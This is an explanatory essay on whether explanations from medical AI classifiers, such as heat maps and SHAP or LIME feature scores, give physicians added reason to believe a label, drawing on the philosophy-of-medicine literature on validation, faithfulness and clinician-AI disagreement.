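# Whether an AI model's explanation gives a physician better reason to believe its classification

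## What it would mean for an explanation to raise a classification's standing

Medical AI models classify patients and images. One model labels a chest X-ray with a class such as "pneumonia", and another grades a brain tumour from an MRI scan. Developers often add an explanation, which is whatever the system shows as the grounds for its classification. This is usually a heat map, a copy of the image with colours over the regions that counted most toward the output. It can also be a list of scores for features such as age or blood pressure, a set of similar past cases, or a few sentences of written reasons. The research field that builds these displays is called explainable AI. Its promise to medicine is that physicians can better judge whether to believe a classification when they see the grounds for it.

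Take a physician with a coughing patient and a chest X-ray that the model has labelled "pneumonia". She opens the heat map. Perhaps the colour lies over the lower part of the right lung. Or perhaps it lies over the letter "R" in the corner of the film, which the radiographer put there to mark the patient's right side. (This does happen: *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a Covid-19 classifier whose heat map lit up exactly such an "R".)

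If the map is accurate and highlights the lung, the physician learns that a region where pneumonia can appear influenced the output. She still doesn't know whether the model responded to a dense patch, the edge of a rib, a tube or something else there. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the interpretability gap and expects clinicians to fill it by assuming the model used the feature they would have picked out themselves. If the map highlights the "R" marker, she learns that something with no bearing on the disease influenced the output. The patient may still have pneumonia, and if sick patients at her hospital happen to get the marker more often, the classification may be right as often as usual.

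The lung patch and the "R" are both determinants, meaning parts of the input that influenced the classification, whether or not they are relevant to the disease.

### What she has before she opens the map

The physician starts with validation, which measures how often the model is right on cases whose true class is already known. The result depends on where the cases come from, which is why *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems rather than one. If validation at her own hospital found that 80 of every 100 "pneumonia" labels were correct, she has reason to be about 80% confident in such a label before she knows anything else about the patient.

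How well supported a classification is as something to believe, given all that the physician knows, is its epistemic standing. Standing is different from truth. A well-supported label can turn out false, and she did nothing wrong in believing it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the same point about relying on advice: a patient who went to the best doctor in the world and had bad luck did not choose badly. Standing also shifts with her knowledge. When a nurse reports a fever, the label gains support although nothing in the model or the image has changed. An explanation raises the standing if it gives her further support of this sort, on top of the 80 in 100. (Whether the 80 in 100 could be enough by itself is in dispute, though *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* treats thorough evaluation and explanation as compatible demands.)

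She cannot get that support by going through the model's working, because the model is opaque. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) use the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. They take those elements to be the steps of a justification. A person may have no access to the steps because the machine generates and discards them too fast, or she may have access but be unable to survey them, which means checking them all in finite time. Nobody can survey an image classifier, although someone who knows the circuitry can survey a program that prints a greeting.

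Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, observe that even the most complex algorithm can be described completely. The problem here is that the description would be unintelligible to a human being, not that anything is kept secret.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a heat map doesn't remove a model's opacity, because a second program computes the map and the physician can't survey that program either. They say she is left with an appealing picture and an unjustified belief that it represents the model's inner workings. They are right that the opacity remains, but that doesn't make the map worthless as evidence. Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that a physician may trust an opaque classifier with a good record of reliability, and she could trust a heat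 map method on the same basis. An engineer can test the method without surveying either program, by covering the highlighted region and running the model again to see whether the output changes, a test known as ablation.

### Report and argument

An explanation can support a classification as a report of what influenced the model's output, or as an argument based on facts about the patient.

In 2014, Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown similarly separated the question of how a system arrived at its prediction from the question of why anyone should believe it, as *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) recounts. They added that a satisfactory answer to the first question also answers the second for a reader with enough expertise. Much of the case for showing heat maps to physicians depends on this hypothesis, which needs evidence. The two questions can have separate answers. Miller's *Explanation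 in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was actually made.

A report has to be faithful. If the map shows the lower lung but the "R" produced the label, the physician has a false belief about the model and no new reason to believe the patient has pneumonia.

An explanation can be a good argument for a classification even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it. Suppose the system's explanation cites a dense patch in the right lower lung and a temperature of 39°C. The physician can check the image and the chart. If both findings are there, pneumonia is more probable, even if the model's label came entirely from the "R". This matters particularly for language models. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out that when a user asks a language model to explain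 its answer, the program simply runs again and generates more text. That text is doubtful as a report of how the model reached its answer, but it can still be a good argument for the answer.

Fok and Weld hold that for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. In their example, an AI system answers that a maze has a way through and draws the path. The user can trace the path and confirm that the answer is right, however the system found it. They compare this with people who solve a problem by intuition and construct the reasoning afterwards. A listener can still check that reasoning, even though it misdescribes how they reached the answer.

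A diagnosis is harder to verify than a path through a maze, and Fok and Weld list medical applications among the tasks where explanations do not usually allow verification. A physician may confirm that there is a dense patch, but tumours and collapsed lung tissue can cause one as well as pneumonia. Finding a mistake in an explanation can also leave open whether the answer is wrong. If a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but another may exist. Similarly, if the "patch" turns out to be the shadow of a rib, the physician loses one reason for the diagnosis but still doesn't know whether the lungs are clear.

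If the physician confirms the patch and the fever, those findings support the diagnosis, and the system has only directed her attention to them. If she had already noticed both, its argument adds nothing. The argument may also leave out evidence against the label. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review that goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s, warns that a justification may persuade users instead of informing them. Its example is the assurance that a system draws on the best physicians in the country, which may help adoption but doesn't help users understand the system's limits.

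### Faithful, plausible, correct

Three properties of an explanation are easily confused. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what influenced the model. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what a physician already believes about the task. Factual correctness is whether its claims about the patient or the image are true, regardless of what influenced the model.

In a pneumonia example from *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), a heat map is plausible if it highlights the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. A radiologist can judge that by eye. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) stresses that faithfulness can't be judged this way, because no one knows the model's internal process. For the same reason, *Explainable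 artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) cautions that clinicians' high ratings of a language model's reasoning are not evidence that the reasoning reveals the model's computation.

Suppose the model based its classification on the "R", and the patient has a dense patch in his left lung. A heat map highlighting the "R" is faithful, but every radiologist will find it implausible. A sentence citing the patch in the left lung is plausible and factually correct, but unfaithful. A sentence citing a patch in the right lung is false, though it seems plausible until the physician looks at the film.

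An explanation can become unfaithful at more than one step. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) splits an explanation into evidence and interpretation. The evidence is e = ξ(x, ŷ, M), where ξ is the method that extracts information from the model M, its input x and its output ŷ. The explanation is E = g(e, x, ŷ, M), where g is the meaning that people attach to the evidence. For a heat map, e is a grid of numbers and g is a claim such as "high numbers mark the regions that drove the label". That claim can be wrong even if the numbers were computed correctly. The physician then adds her own interpretation ("it was the dense patch"), which nobody has tested.

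Lago and colleagues would test plausibility before fidelity, their word for faithfulness, and show physicians only methods that do well on both. Jin and colleagues would test faithfulness first. Theirs is the better order, because a faithful method produces implausible maps when a model relies on the wrong things, and a plausibility screen could discard the method for being accurate. Lago and colleagues describe such a map, which correctly shows a flawed classifier relying on patient information in the image background. They set no pass mark for any of their criteria, so a tester could make allowance for cases like this, but testing plausibility first makes that less likely.

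### How far a finding should move belief

Physicians can measure how strongly a finding supports a diagnosis by its likelihood ratio. If a blood test is positive in 90% of patients who have an infection and in 30% of those who don't, a positive result is three times as common when the infection is present, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds of infection before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. Odds of 1 to 2 (a probability of 33%) would become 3 to 2 (60%). Even a striking result should not change a physician's estimate if it is equally common in both groups, because its ratio is then 1.

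An explanation is also a finding, so the same arithmetic applies to it. Of the earlier 100 "pneumonia" labels, 80 are correct. With invented figures, if the heat map highlights the lung in 72 of the 80 correct cases and 9 of the 20 wrong ones, the rates are 90% and 45%, a ratio of 2. Of the 81 cases where the map highlights the lung, 72 are correct, so such a map raises the probability that the label is correct from 80% to 89%. Of the other 19, where it highlights the marker, 8 are correct, so the probability falls to 42%. If the map instead highlighted the lung in 18 of the 20 wrong cases, the ratio would be 1, and a sensible map would leave the probability at 80%.

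The physician cannot work out this likelihood ratio from the map alone. Someone has to count how often such maps accompany right and wrong labels. Similar care is needed when the explanation is an argument that points to a finding, such as a dense patch. The patch has its own likelihood ratio for pneumonia, but if the model based its label on that patch, multiplying the odds once for the label and again for the patch counts the same evidence twice.

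### This patient and later ones

A physician will want to know whether to believe the model's label for one patient, and also how far to believe its labels for future patients. An explanation can affect the answers to these two questions differently.

The map over the "R" may matter more for later patients than for this one. If he does have pneumonia, the model was, in Fok and Weld's phrase, "right for the wrong reason", and a physician would be mistaken to reject the label because of the map. But the same model may fail badly where radiographers use a different marker. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help a person understand a system's capabilities better over time. *Explaining Explanations in AI* notes that an explanation of one decision covers only the part of the model relevant to that decision, and provides no evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy. One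 faithful map over the "R" is enough to refute the claim that the model ignores markers, but no single map over the lung can establish that claim. An argument that checks out supports today's diagnosis but doesn't change how far the physician should trust the model's future labels, because the argument would have checked out whatever the model had used to reach its label.

### The four links

The inference that heat maps invite is short: the map shows the lung, so the label deserves more belief. It depends on four links.

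1. The explanation is faithful. The lower lung really did move the output.
2. The determinants are medically relevant, and the physician can tell that they are. What counted was something like the dense patch, and not a tube that happened to lie across it.
3. Relevance goes with truth. Among this model's labels, those with relevant determinants are right more often than the rest, which is to say that the likelihood ratio is above 1. This can fail even when the links before it hold, because a model can take a tumour for pneumonia on the strength of a real and relevant patch. Fok and Weld call such cases "plausible but wrong".
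4. The physician responds to the difference. She believes the label more when the lung is lit and less when the "R" is lit. If any coloured map reassures her, the information is lost on her.

In practice, people may skip some of these. Jin and colleagues observed that the neurosurgeons in their study, who were reading heat maps of brain tumours, tended to assume that a map was completely faithful and then to accept or reject the model's suggestion by how plausible the map looked. This also takes for granted the link between relevance and truth. An explanation that works as an argument can do without faithfulness, but it must be factually correct, and the physician has to establish that herself by examining the film and the patient.

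## Whether proven accuracy is enough or a physician also needs reasons

Working through those four links takes time, and a physician with a validated model may reasonably ask why she should do it. If 80 of every 100 "pneumonia" labels at her hospital are correct, she may need no other reason to believe one.

Holm names the two sides of this dispute. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using the output of a black-box system (one whose workings nobody can follow) if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she also needs a post-hoc explanation, which a tool constructs after the fact to help her understand why the system produced that output.

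On one view, validation is enough to justify a physician in believing the model's classification, while on another she also needs an explanation. A third position is that she may be justified without an explanation but better justified with one. Most of the published arguments are about whether an explanation is necessary. Several of them show that it isn't, but this doesn't count against the third position.

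### Reasons for the patient

Holm defends the Explanation View roughly as follows. In evidence-based medicine, a physician should combine the best research with her own expertise and the patient's values. Respecting those values usually means shared decision-making, in which physician and patient deliberate together using the same information. They can't deliberate about a recommendation if neither knows the reasons for it. Validation measures how often the system is right but doesn't give them the reasons for a particular recommendation, so it isn't enough for shared decisions.

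Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer and places removing both breasts first. The patient will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and saying that the system is very accurate doesn't answer that question.

This argument is persuasive about treatment but has less force for classifications, because Holm grants that adequate validation can justify a clinician in thinking that the system is right. The demand for explanation comes from the ideal of shared decision-making. The argument is therefore about what a physician owes her patient before they act, and it does not change how much reason validation gives her to believe a "pneumonia" label.

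It's also doubtful that post-hoc tools give this patient what she is asking for. She wants to know why removing both breasts gives better results in cases like hers, which is a question about cancer and surgery. A list showing that her age and the size of the tumour weighed most in the ranking would describe the model, but it wouldn't give her the argument she needs.

Bjerring and Busch expect AI systems to become more accurate and knowledgeable than practitioners. They hold that practitioners will then have a prima facie duty (one that stands unless something outweighs it) to align their verdicts with the systems'. This claim is stronger than the Validation View, which only permits a physician to rely on the output.

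### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

*Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, makes the best-known case that proven accuracy is enough. London argues that medicine already uses treatments nobody can explain, as long as there is good evidence that they work. Clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. By the same reasoning, a physician who accepts lithium should not reject a model of proven accuracy because it is opaque.

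An explanation can also lead physicians to harm patients. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, give the example of dopamine. It makes patients pass more urine, so physicians gave it to prevent acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Randomised trials then associated it with more kidney injury and more deaths, and physicians abandoned it. They had been right about its effect on urine but wrong to infer that it would prevent kidney injury. Physicians who relied on the trial results alone would have done better than those who relied on the physiological reasoning.

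One reply to London, which Pierce and colleagues endorse, is that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. Even if a developer freezes an algorithm, the conditions in which it is used still change. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, describe hospitals that adopted an algorithm from the company Epic early in the Covid pandemic to predict which patients would deteriorate. Eight months later the algorithm was the same, but the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed.

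This shows that validation goes out of date, but not that an explanation would have served the hospitals better than retesting. Understanding how a device works doesn't make testing unnecessary either. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, a method that is well understood. But its makers tested it on a predominantly white population, and according to Theunissen and Browning it often overestimates oxygen levels in people with darker skin.

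London also argues that the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain, so a rule in favour of explainable models will sometimes lead to the use of a less accurate one, with worse outcomes for patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for this. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that accuracy alone doesn't benefit anyone. Physicians may ignore or misapply a model that they can't interpret. In that case, a less accurate model that they understand could do more good, and London's preference for accuracy would be the lethal prejudice. Thomas Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), likewise prefers models that are interpretable by design.

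Which side is right will vary from model to model, and trials could settle it. But the dispute is about which model to build. Adding a heat map to a finished classifier doesn't change its accuracy, so London's warning gives the physician no reason to avoid looking at the map, unless looking at it makes her own decisions worse, which is possible.

The aspirin argument seems to defeat the claim that a physician always needs an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen reach a similar conclusion after reviewing the literature on both sides. They find a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

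### What makes a process reliable

Computational reliabilism is an attempt to specify what counts as proof that a model is accurate. Durán and Formanek proposed it for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medicine. It is based on reliabilism, the philosophical view that, roughly, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain how the process works. For example, someone who expects rain because the national weather service forecasts it is justified even if they know no meteorology.

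Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, work the theory out for forensic AI, which compares faces and voices for the courts. They sort the grounds for calling an algorithm reliable into three types, and all of them carry over to the pneumonia model:

- Technical indicators include validation, how closely the test cases resemble the case at hand, whether the algorithm holds up on varied data, and the quality of the software.
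- Scientific indicators concern whether existing knowledge supports the task. Pneumonia does show on chest X-rays, so there is something in the image for a model to find.
- Social indicators include peer review, agreed standards, certification and open debate among experts.

This makes computational reliabilism more demanding than the simplest form of the Validation View, which requires only a good score. Durán and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 2016 program by Wu and Zhang that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 90%. They say its classifications would be easy to explain by listing features such as the distance between the eyes and the curvature of the nose. They still refuse to believe its output, and rightly, because no scientific theory connects facial features with criminal behaviour, as Wu and Zhang readily admitted.

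The example is less clear-cut than it looks, though. Durán and colleagues point out that law enforcement supplied the photographs of criminals while the others came from the web, so the program may have learned to tell one kind of photograph from another. Convictions are also a poor record of who has committed crimes. Because of these faults, nobody had measured how accurately the program identified people who had committed crimes, and a defender of the Validation View could reject the program on technical grounds alone.

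A harder case would be a program that stayed accurate on new photographs from every source but still had no theory behind it. Aspirin was known to work for decades before anyone could explain how, and physicians were right to use it. Because the program's result was so improbable to begin with, the lack of a theory is better treated as a reason for much stricter testing than as a reason to reject the program. Durán and colleagues allow for this, since they let strong grounds of one type make up for missing grounds of another. The photograph example does undermine trust in lists of features, because nobody could learn from "distance between the eyes" that the two groups of photographs came from different sources.

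Durán and colleagues acknowledge that computational reliabilism has no objective way to weigh its indicators against each other. When only a few indicators are available, as with proprietary software, those few can largely determine the verdict. A physician also can't convert the indicators into a number like 80 in 100.

These reliabilists also concede that if someone could fully explain the workings of an algorithm, this would count among the social indicators and "would certainly increase our justification for believing its output". But they deny that explanation is required, and they doubt that the available tools provide it.

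Part of that doubt is Durán and Jongsma's objection that the program producing a heat map is opaque too. A good record for the map method itself would resolve this objection, but the classifier's record would not, because a classifier being right 95% of the time is not evidence that an untested map method works.

### Classifying twice

Durán also argues, in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021), that people have long mistaken classifications for explanations. A scientific explanation consists of something to be explained, something that explains it, and a relation that connects the two. A heat map, for example, sorts the regions of an image by how much they influenced the model's classification. It doesn't show why a dense patch should be associated with pneumonia or why the model responds to it.

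A heat map that only classifies again adds no understanding, but it can still be evidence. Physicians rely on blood tests every day, although these tests don't explain why a patient is ill either. Physicians could come to trust such a heat map in the same way, though this doesn't show that any map has earned that trust.

### Today's patient and tomorrow's

Pierce and colleagues use Durán's distinction to argue for a middle position. They imagine a clinician in a busy intensive care unit who receives a system's interpretation of a patient's data. She most likely cares only about its accuracy, and they think accuracy is enough to justify acting on the interpretation. This would be true even if the theory behind the system turned out to be misguided, as long as the system was more accurate than any other tool she had.

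They argue that causal explanation helps with future patients. A model that has learned only associations can predict well while circumstances stay the same. But if the model's classifications depend partly on the type of X-ray machine, it may fail at a hospital with different machines. Someone who understands what causes the disease, and what causes the marks on the image, can judge which associations should still hold at the new hospital.

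Understanding causes also matters for finding treatments. Patients with sepsis who develop acute kidney injury die more often. But sepsis can kill in many other ways, so a perfect drug against kidney injury might save fewer lives than the association suggests. Even a perfectly accurate predictor of kidney injury couldn't show how many lives the drug would save. Pierce and colleagues add that a causal explanation isn't sufficient either. Because of the dopamine story, they insist that new interventions go through clinical trials regardless of the theory behind them.

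They say that accuracy suffices for today's patient, but also that accuracy justifies using a system across a whole group and can't show when the system is wrong about one individual. These claims are in some tension, because today's patient is one individual. The claims are compatible if "suffices" means that the physician does nothing wrong in believing the label. If 80 of 100 labels are correct, she may believe each of them, and she will be mistaken about 20 patients. Anything that helped her identify some of those 20 would be worth having, even though she was justified without it.

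This argument supports heat maps less than it may seem to. The causal knowledge that Pierce and colleagues want comes from research on the disease, sometimes over decades, not from a heat map. A map might help later patients by exposing a determinant like the "R", and somebody could then test the model on images without it. Relying on accuracy also requires that the developer and the physician mean the same thing by the label, which they often don't for acute kidney injury.

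### What the developers can tell her

Theunissen and Browning think both camps overlook what a physician needs to know before she can interpret an accuracy score or a heat map: how the developers built the system, which patients and conditions it suits, and who will check it over time. They call an account of these things an institutional explanation.

One of their cases is a Google system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. It was about 90% accurate, on a par with humans, but only on well-lit, perfectly centred images like the ones its developers had trained it on. In clinics, many photographs were dim, blurred or off-centre. The system did much worse on these or couldn't read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

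A neural network predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for those without it. Physicians found this absurd, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the prediction was correct: patients with asthma survived more often because hospitals treated them sooner and more aggressively. The prediction was accurate for patients who get the usual care, but it would be a terrible reason to send someone with asthma home.

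Theunissen and Browning argue that a post-hoc explanation wouldn't have resolved this. It would have named asthma as the most predictive feature but couldn't have named aggressive treatment, because no single input corresponded to it. The physicians would have learned from an institutional explanation that the forecasts assumed the normal care for each kind of patient. That seems right, but it slightly undervalues the feature list. A physician who sees that asthma lowered the predicted risk knows to ask the developers about it, which she may never do if she sees only "low risk".

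An institutional explanation is the same for every patient, apart from warnings about particular groups, such as a warning that a skin cancer model trained mostly on light skin may be less reliable on dark skin. A physician can use it to judge whether the 80 in 100 figure applies to a patient like hers, but if two patients of the same kind get the same label, she can't use it to decide which label to doubt.

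### When physician and model disagree

*Percentages and reasons* (Herrmann et al., 2024) argues that when a physician thinks a black-box system is wrong, she may have no rational way to resolve the disagreement.

They rely on a distinction from the philosophy of disagreement. Someone who sees rain has first-order evidence that it is raining, while someone whose friend reports rain has higher-order evidence, which is evidence that somebody else has evidence. The physician's own observations of a skin lesion are first-order evidence. The model's label "melanoma" is higher-order evidence, backed only by the model's success rate. If a colleague disagreed with her, she could ask what he had seen and point to what she had seen, but she can't do this with the model.

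A physician should follow a model that is always right, and keep her own diagnosis if the model is right less often than she is. If they are equally accurate, she should re-examine the case and may then stand by her judgment. The usual situation is more difficult because the model is right more often than she is but not always, say in 95% of cases against her 85%.

Herrmann and colleagues object that the physician can't simply go with the model's 95%, because that figure isn't comparable to her own. She can judge how well her own rate applies to a given case, since she knows whether she is tired, whether the image is unusual and whether this is a textbook case. She can't do the same for the model, because models make strange errors. One image classifier classified a dragonfly as a manhole cover with 99% probability. A case that looks easy to a physician may be very hard for the model because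 of, for example, a different camera or contrast medium, which she may not be able to detect from the image.

In some experiments, people could predict which images a model would get wrong. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that this carries over to medicine. The participants looked at everyday objects and already knew the right answer, while a physician consults a model because she may not know it.

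They think a heat map doesn't solve the physician's problem. If it highlights tissue far from the suspected tumour, the model might have made a strange error, or it might have picked up a real correlation that medicine hasn't discovered yet. The map shows which region affected the classification but not why, so she can't tell which it is. Similar cases from the training data wouldn't settle this either, because working out whether a pattern in them is chance or a real correlation would take a research project, which isn't the attending physician's job.

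"Rationally irresolvable" is too strong, however. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the only question is whether there is a tumour, and the model is wrong in 50 of them and the physician in 150. If they never err on the same case, they disagree 200 times and the model is right in 150 of those, or 75%. If they share some errors, the model is right in an even higher share of the disagreements. So when she has nothing else to go on, the success rates give her reason to favour the model's answer, though she can't use them to identify the disagreements in which she is right.

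Sometimes the physician has evidence that the model lacked. If her diagnosis rests on what she felt when she examined the patient, and the model had only the scan, then the 95% is little guide to this case, as Herrmann and colleagues accept. She can know what the model was missing without a heat map.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) builds on such differences in evidence. It criticises three fixed rules for handling a disagreement: defer to the system, overrule it, or get a second opinion from another physician. In its invented test case, a system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding, but Dr. Parker prefers to monitor the patient without treatment.

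Deferring to the system would ignore things that Dr. Parker knows and it doesn't, such as how the patient looks and the patient's fear of bleeding. Always overruling the system would discard whatever it had detected. The guidelines that call for human control rarely specify when a physician should use it. Consulting a second physician takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and that physician may propose yet another treatment.

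Pozzi and colleagues recommend asking where the disagreement comes from. The physician and the system may be using different evidence, weighing the same evidence differently, or giving priority to preventing different harms. Dr. Parker might end up compromising by prescribing a short course of blood thinners. A compromise isn't correct just because it lies in the middle, and "tumour" and "no tumour" have no halfway point. But a physician can respond to a disputed classification by repeating the test or looking for more evidence, which Pozzi and colleagues also recommend.

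They also warn that the physician and the system can both be wrong at once, and a matching answer may then make her more confident in her mistake. The second-opinion rule misses these cases because it calls for scrutiny only when the two differ. This counts against any policy of reading the explanation only when the label surprises the physician.

To find the source of a disagreement, a physician has to know at least what information the system received. She can't learn this from an accuracy figure alone, but it is much less than the Explanation View requires.

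### Whether people get an easier test

Many critics reject post-hoc explanations because they only approximate what the model did. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong, since a completely faithful one would equal the original model, and nobody would then need that model.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an approximation can still be useful. Scientists learn from models that are literally false, and Holm gives the ideal gas law as an example. An explanation may help a physician predict how the output would change if the input changed, which is a kind of understanding. It may also help her tell right outputs from wrong ones. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than those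 who saw only the model's output.

Rudin's argument proves less than it appears to, because it applies only to an explanation of everything the model computes. A claim about one output, such as "the lower lung counted for more than the marker", can be true without reproducing the model, just as a short summary can be accurate. The comparison with the gas law is also imperfect, because physicists know when the law is inaccurate and by how much, whereas Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to reach the standard of validated scientific models. There is evidence that some of these methods misidentify what the model used.

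Hatherley and colleagues also argue that it is unfair to hold a heat map to a higher standard than a human expert's explanation. Medicine relies on experts' explanations even though they often don't match how the experts reached their judgments, can be biased, and can make listeners overconfident.

Some authors use this double-standard objection to argue that explanations are unnecessary, since we trust colleagues whose minds are opaque to us. Hatherley and colleagues instead use it to argue that imperfect explanations are good enough.

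*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) responds to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen in a debate about AI in science. Koskinen holds that scientists must be able to take responsibility for how they reached a result, and that they can't do so when an opaque system did the classifying. Peters answers that human minds are opaque too. A scientist who classifies by eye can't guarantee that irrelevant features had no unconscious influence, so by Koskinen's standard nobody could trust any scientist.

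Koskinen replies that scientists can publicly provide everything others need to evaluate a conclusion, but a post-hoc analysis of an AI system can't. Peters responds with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to the amyloid plaques (protein deposits typical of the disease) and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that her past classifications were highly accurate. Peters argues that if this is enough for others to evaluate her diagnosis, an opaque model with a good explanation tool can in principle offer the same.

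The example works, but mostly because none of the radiologist's grounds depends on what went on in her head. Validation and institutional explanations cover grounds like her training and record, and a colleague can check the scan for the plaques. Peters doesn't claim that reliability alone is enough, and asks developers to make sure that their explanations are sufficiently faithful, for instance by ablating the highlighted features.

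There are good objections to the idea that people and models are on a par. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a fellow physician who believes in an unfamiliar correlation can say so and argue for it. Physicians also have long experience of what confuses other physicians, but no comparable experience with models. Pierce and colleagues note that we have control over how an algorithm works that we don't have over how aspirin works. Developers can choose to build something easier to check, so it isn't unfair to ask them to.

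Hatherley and colleagues themselves mention another difficulty in a footnote. A manager might turn down a technical improvement and blame the budget, when the real worry is what the change would do to the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to refuse, but the manager will still refuse when the money arrives. A made-up rationale from a model or a colleague is just as poor a guide to the next case, even if it supports today's diagnosis well.

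A colleague's reasons deserve weight to the extent that physicians with good reasons are right more often than physicians with bad ones. A heat map can be tested the same way, and it may pass or fail regardless of how the colleague's reasons do. Fairness to the model or the colleague is probably the wrong consideration, since neither has a right to be believed.

### The remaining question

The dispute is over whether an explanation adds evidence, beyond what validation provides, about whether a label is correct. A heat map adds such evidence only if its likelihood ratio differs from 1, meaning that correct and incorrect labels tend to come with different maps.

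Even then, the physician might learn nothing new from the difference. Many models output a confidence score with each label. If the maps look odd only when the score is low, a physician who can see the score gains nothing from the maps. The explanation helps only if it adds information to what she already has, including the score, the chart and her own reading of the film.

Ferrario (2024) argues in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* that a person's degree of confidence that a system deserves trust is justified if it comes from an assessment process that tends to match people's confidence to how trustworthy the system actually is. Looking at an explanation can be one step in such a process. Researchers can test whether this step helps by comparing physicians who take it with physicians who skip it, to see whose confidence better matches the system's trustworthiness.

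If the explanation adds nothing, Holm's patient may still deserve to hear why the physician recommends an operation. The physician would have to find those reasons in medical research and the patient's circumstances, because a map that appears equally often with right and wrong labels can't provide them. If the explanation does add something, the physician would have good reason to look at it, even if the Validation View is correct that she was justified in believing the classification without it.

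## Whether heat maps and feature scores show what the model used

Most heat maps and feature lists come from attribution methods, which score each part of the input for its influence on the output. Physicians are most likely to see SHAP for tables of patient data, LIME for tables or images, and Grad-CAM for images. These methods compute different quantities, so their scores for the same classification can conflict even when every calculation is correct.

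### How the methods work

SHAP divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and a reference prediction among her findings. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The program needs the trained model, the patient's data and some reference patients. It replaces some of the patient's findings with reference values, runs the model, and repeats this for other combinations. A finding's score is the change in the model's output when the program restores the patient's own value for that finding, averaged over every order in which it could restore the findings.

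Suppose a patient has a fever and is of advanced age, and a model predicts a pneumonia risk of 0.70. The model would predict 0.20 for someone with neither feature, 0.30 for someone with fever alone and 0.40 for someone with advanced age alone.

| Order | Fever adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first, then age | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Age first, then fever | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

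The physician sees two bars, 0.20 for fever and 0.30 for age. They add up to 0.50, the rise from 0.20 to 0.70.

The bars don't show the interaction between the two findings. Fever alone raises the risk by 0.10, age alone raises it by 0.20, and the two together add a further 0.20. SHAP splits that extra 0.20 equally between them. A different model, in which fever always adds 0.20 and age always adds 0.30, would produce the same two bars. But if the fever went away, the first model's prediction would fall to 0.40 and the other model's to 0.50.

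LIME approximates how the model behaves on cases similar to one patient's. It makes altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of the findings. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The physician sees the formula's weights or, for an image, the patches with the largest weights.

In the fever example, if the program uses only the patient and the two copies that each lack one finding, the formula fits perfectly with weights of 0.30 for fever and 0.40 for age. It then predicts zero risk for someone with neither finding, where the model predicts 0.20. If the copy with neither finding counts as much as the others, the weights become 0.20 and 0.30, the same as the SHAP scores. The weights therefore depend on how far from the patient the formula has to hold, a setting the physician probably never sees.

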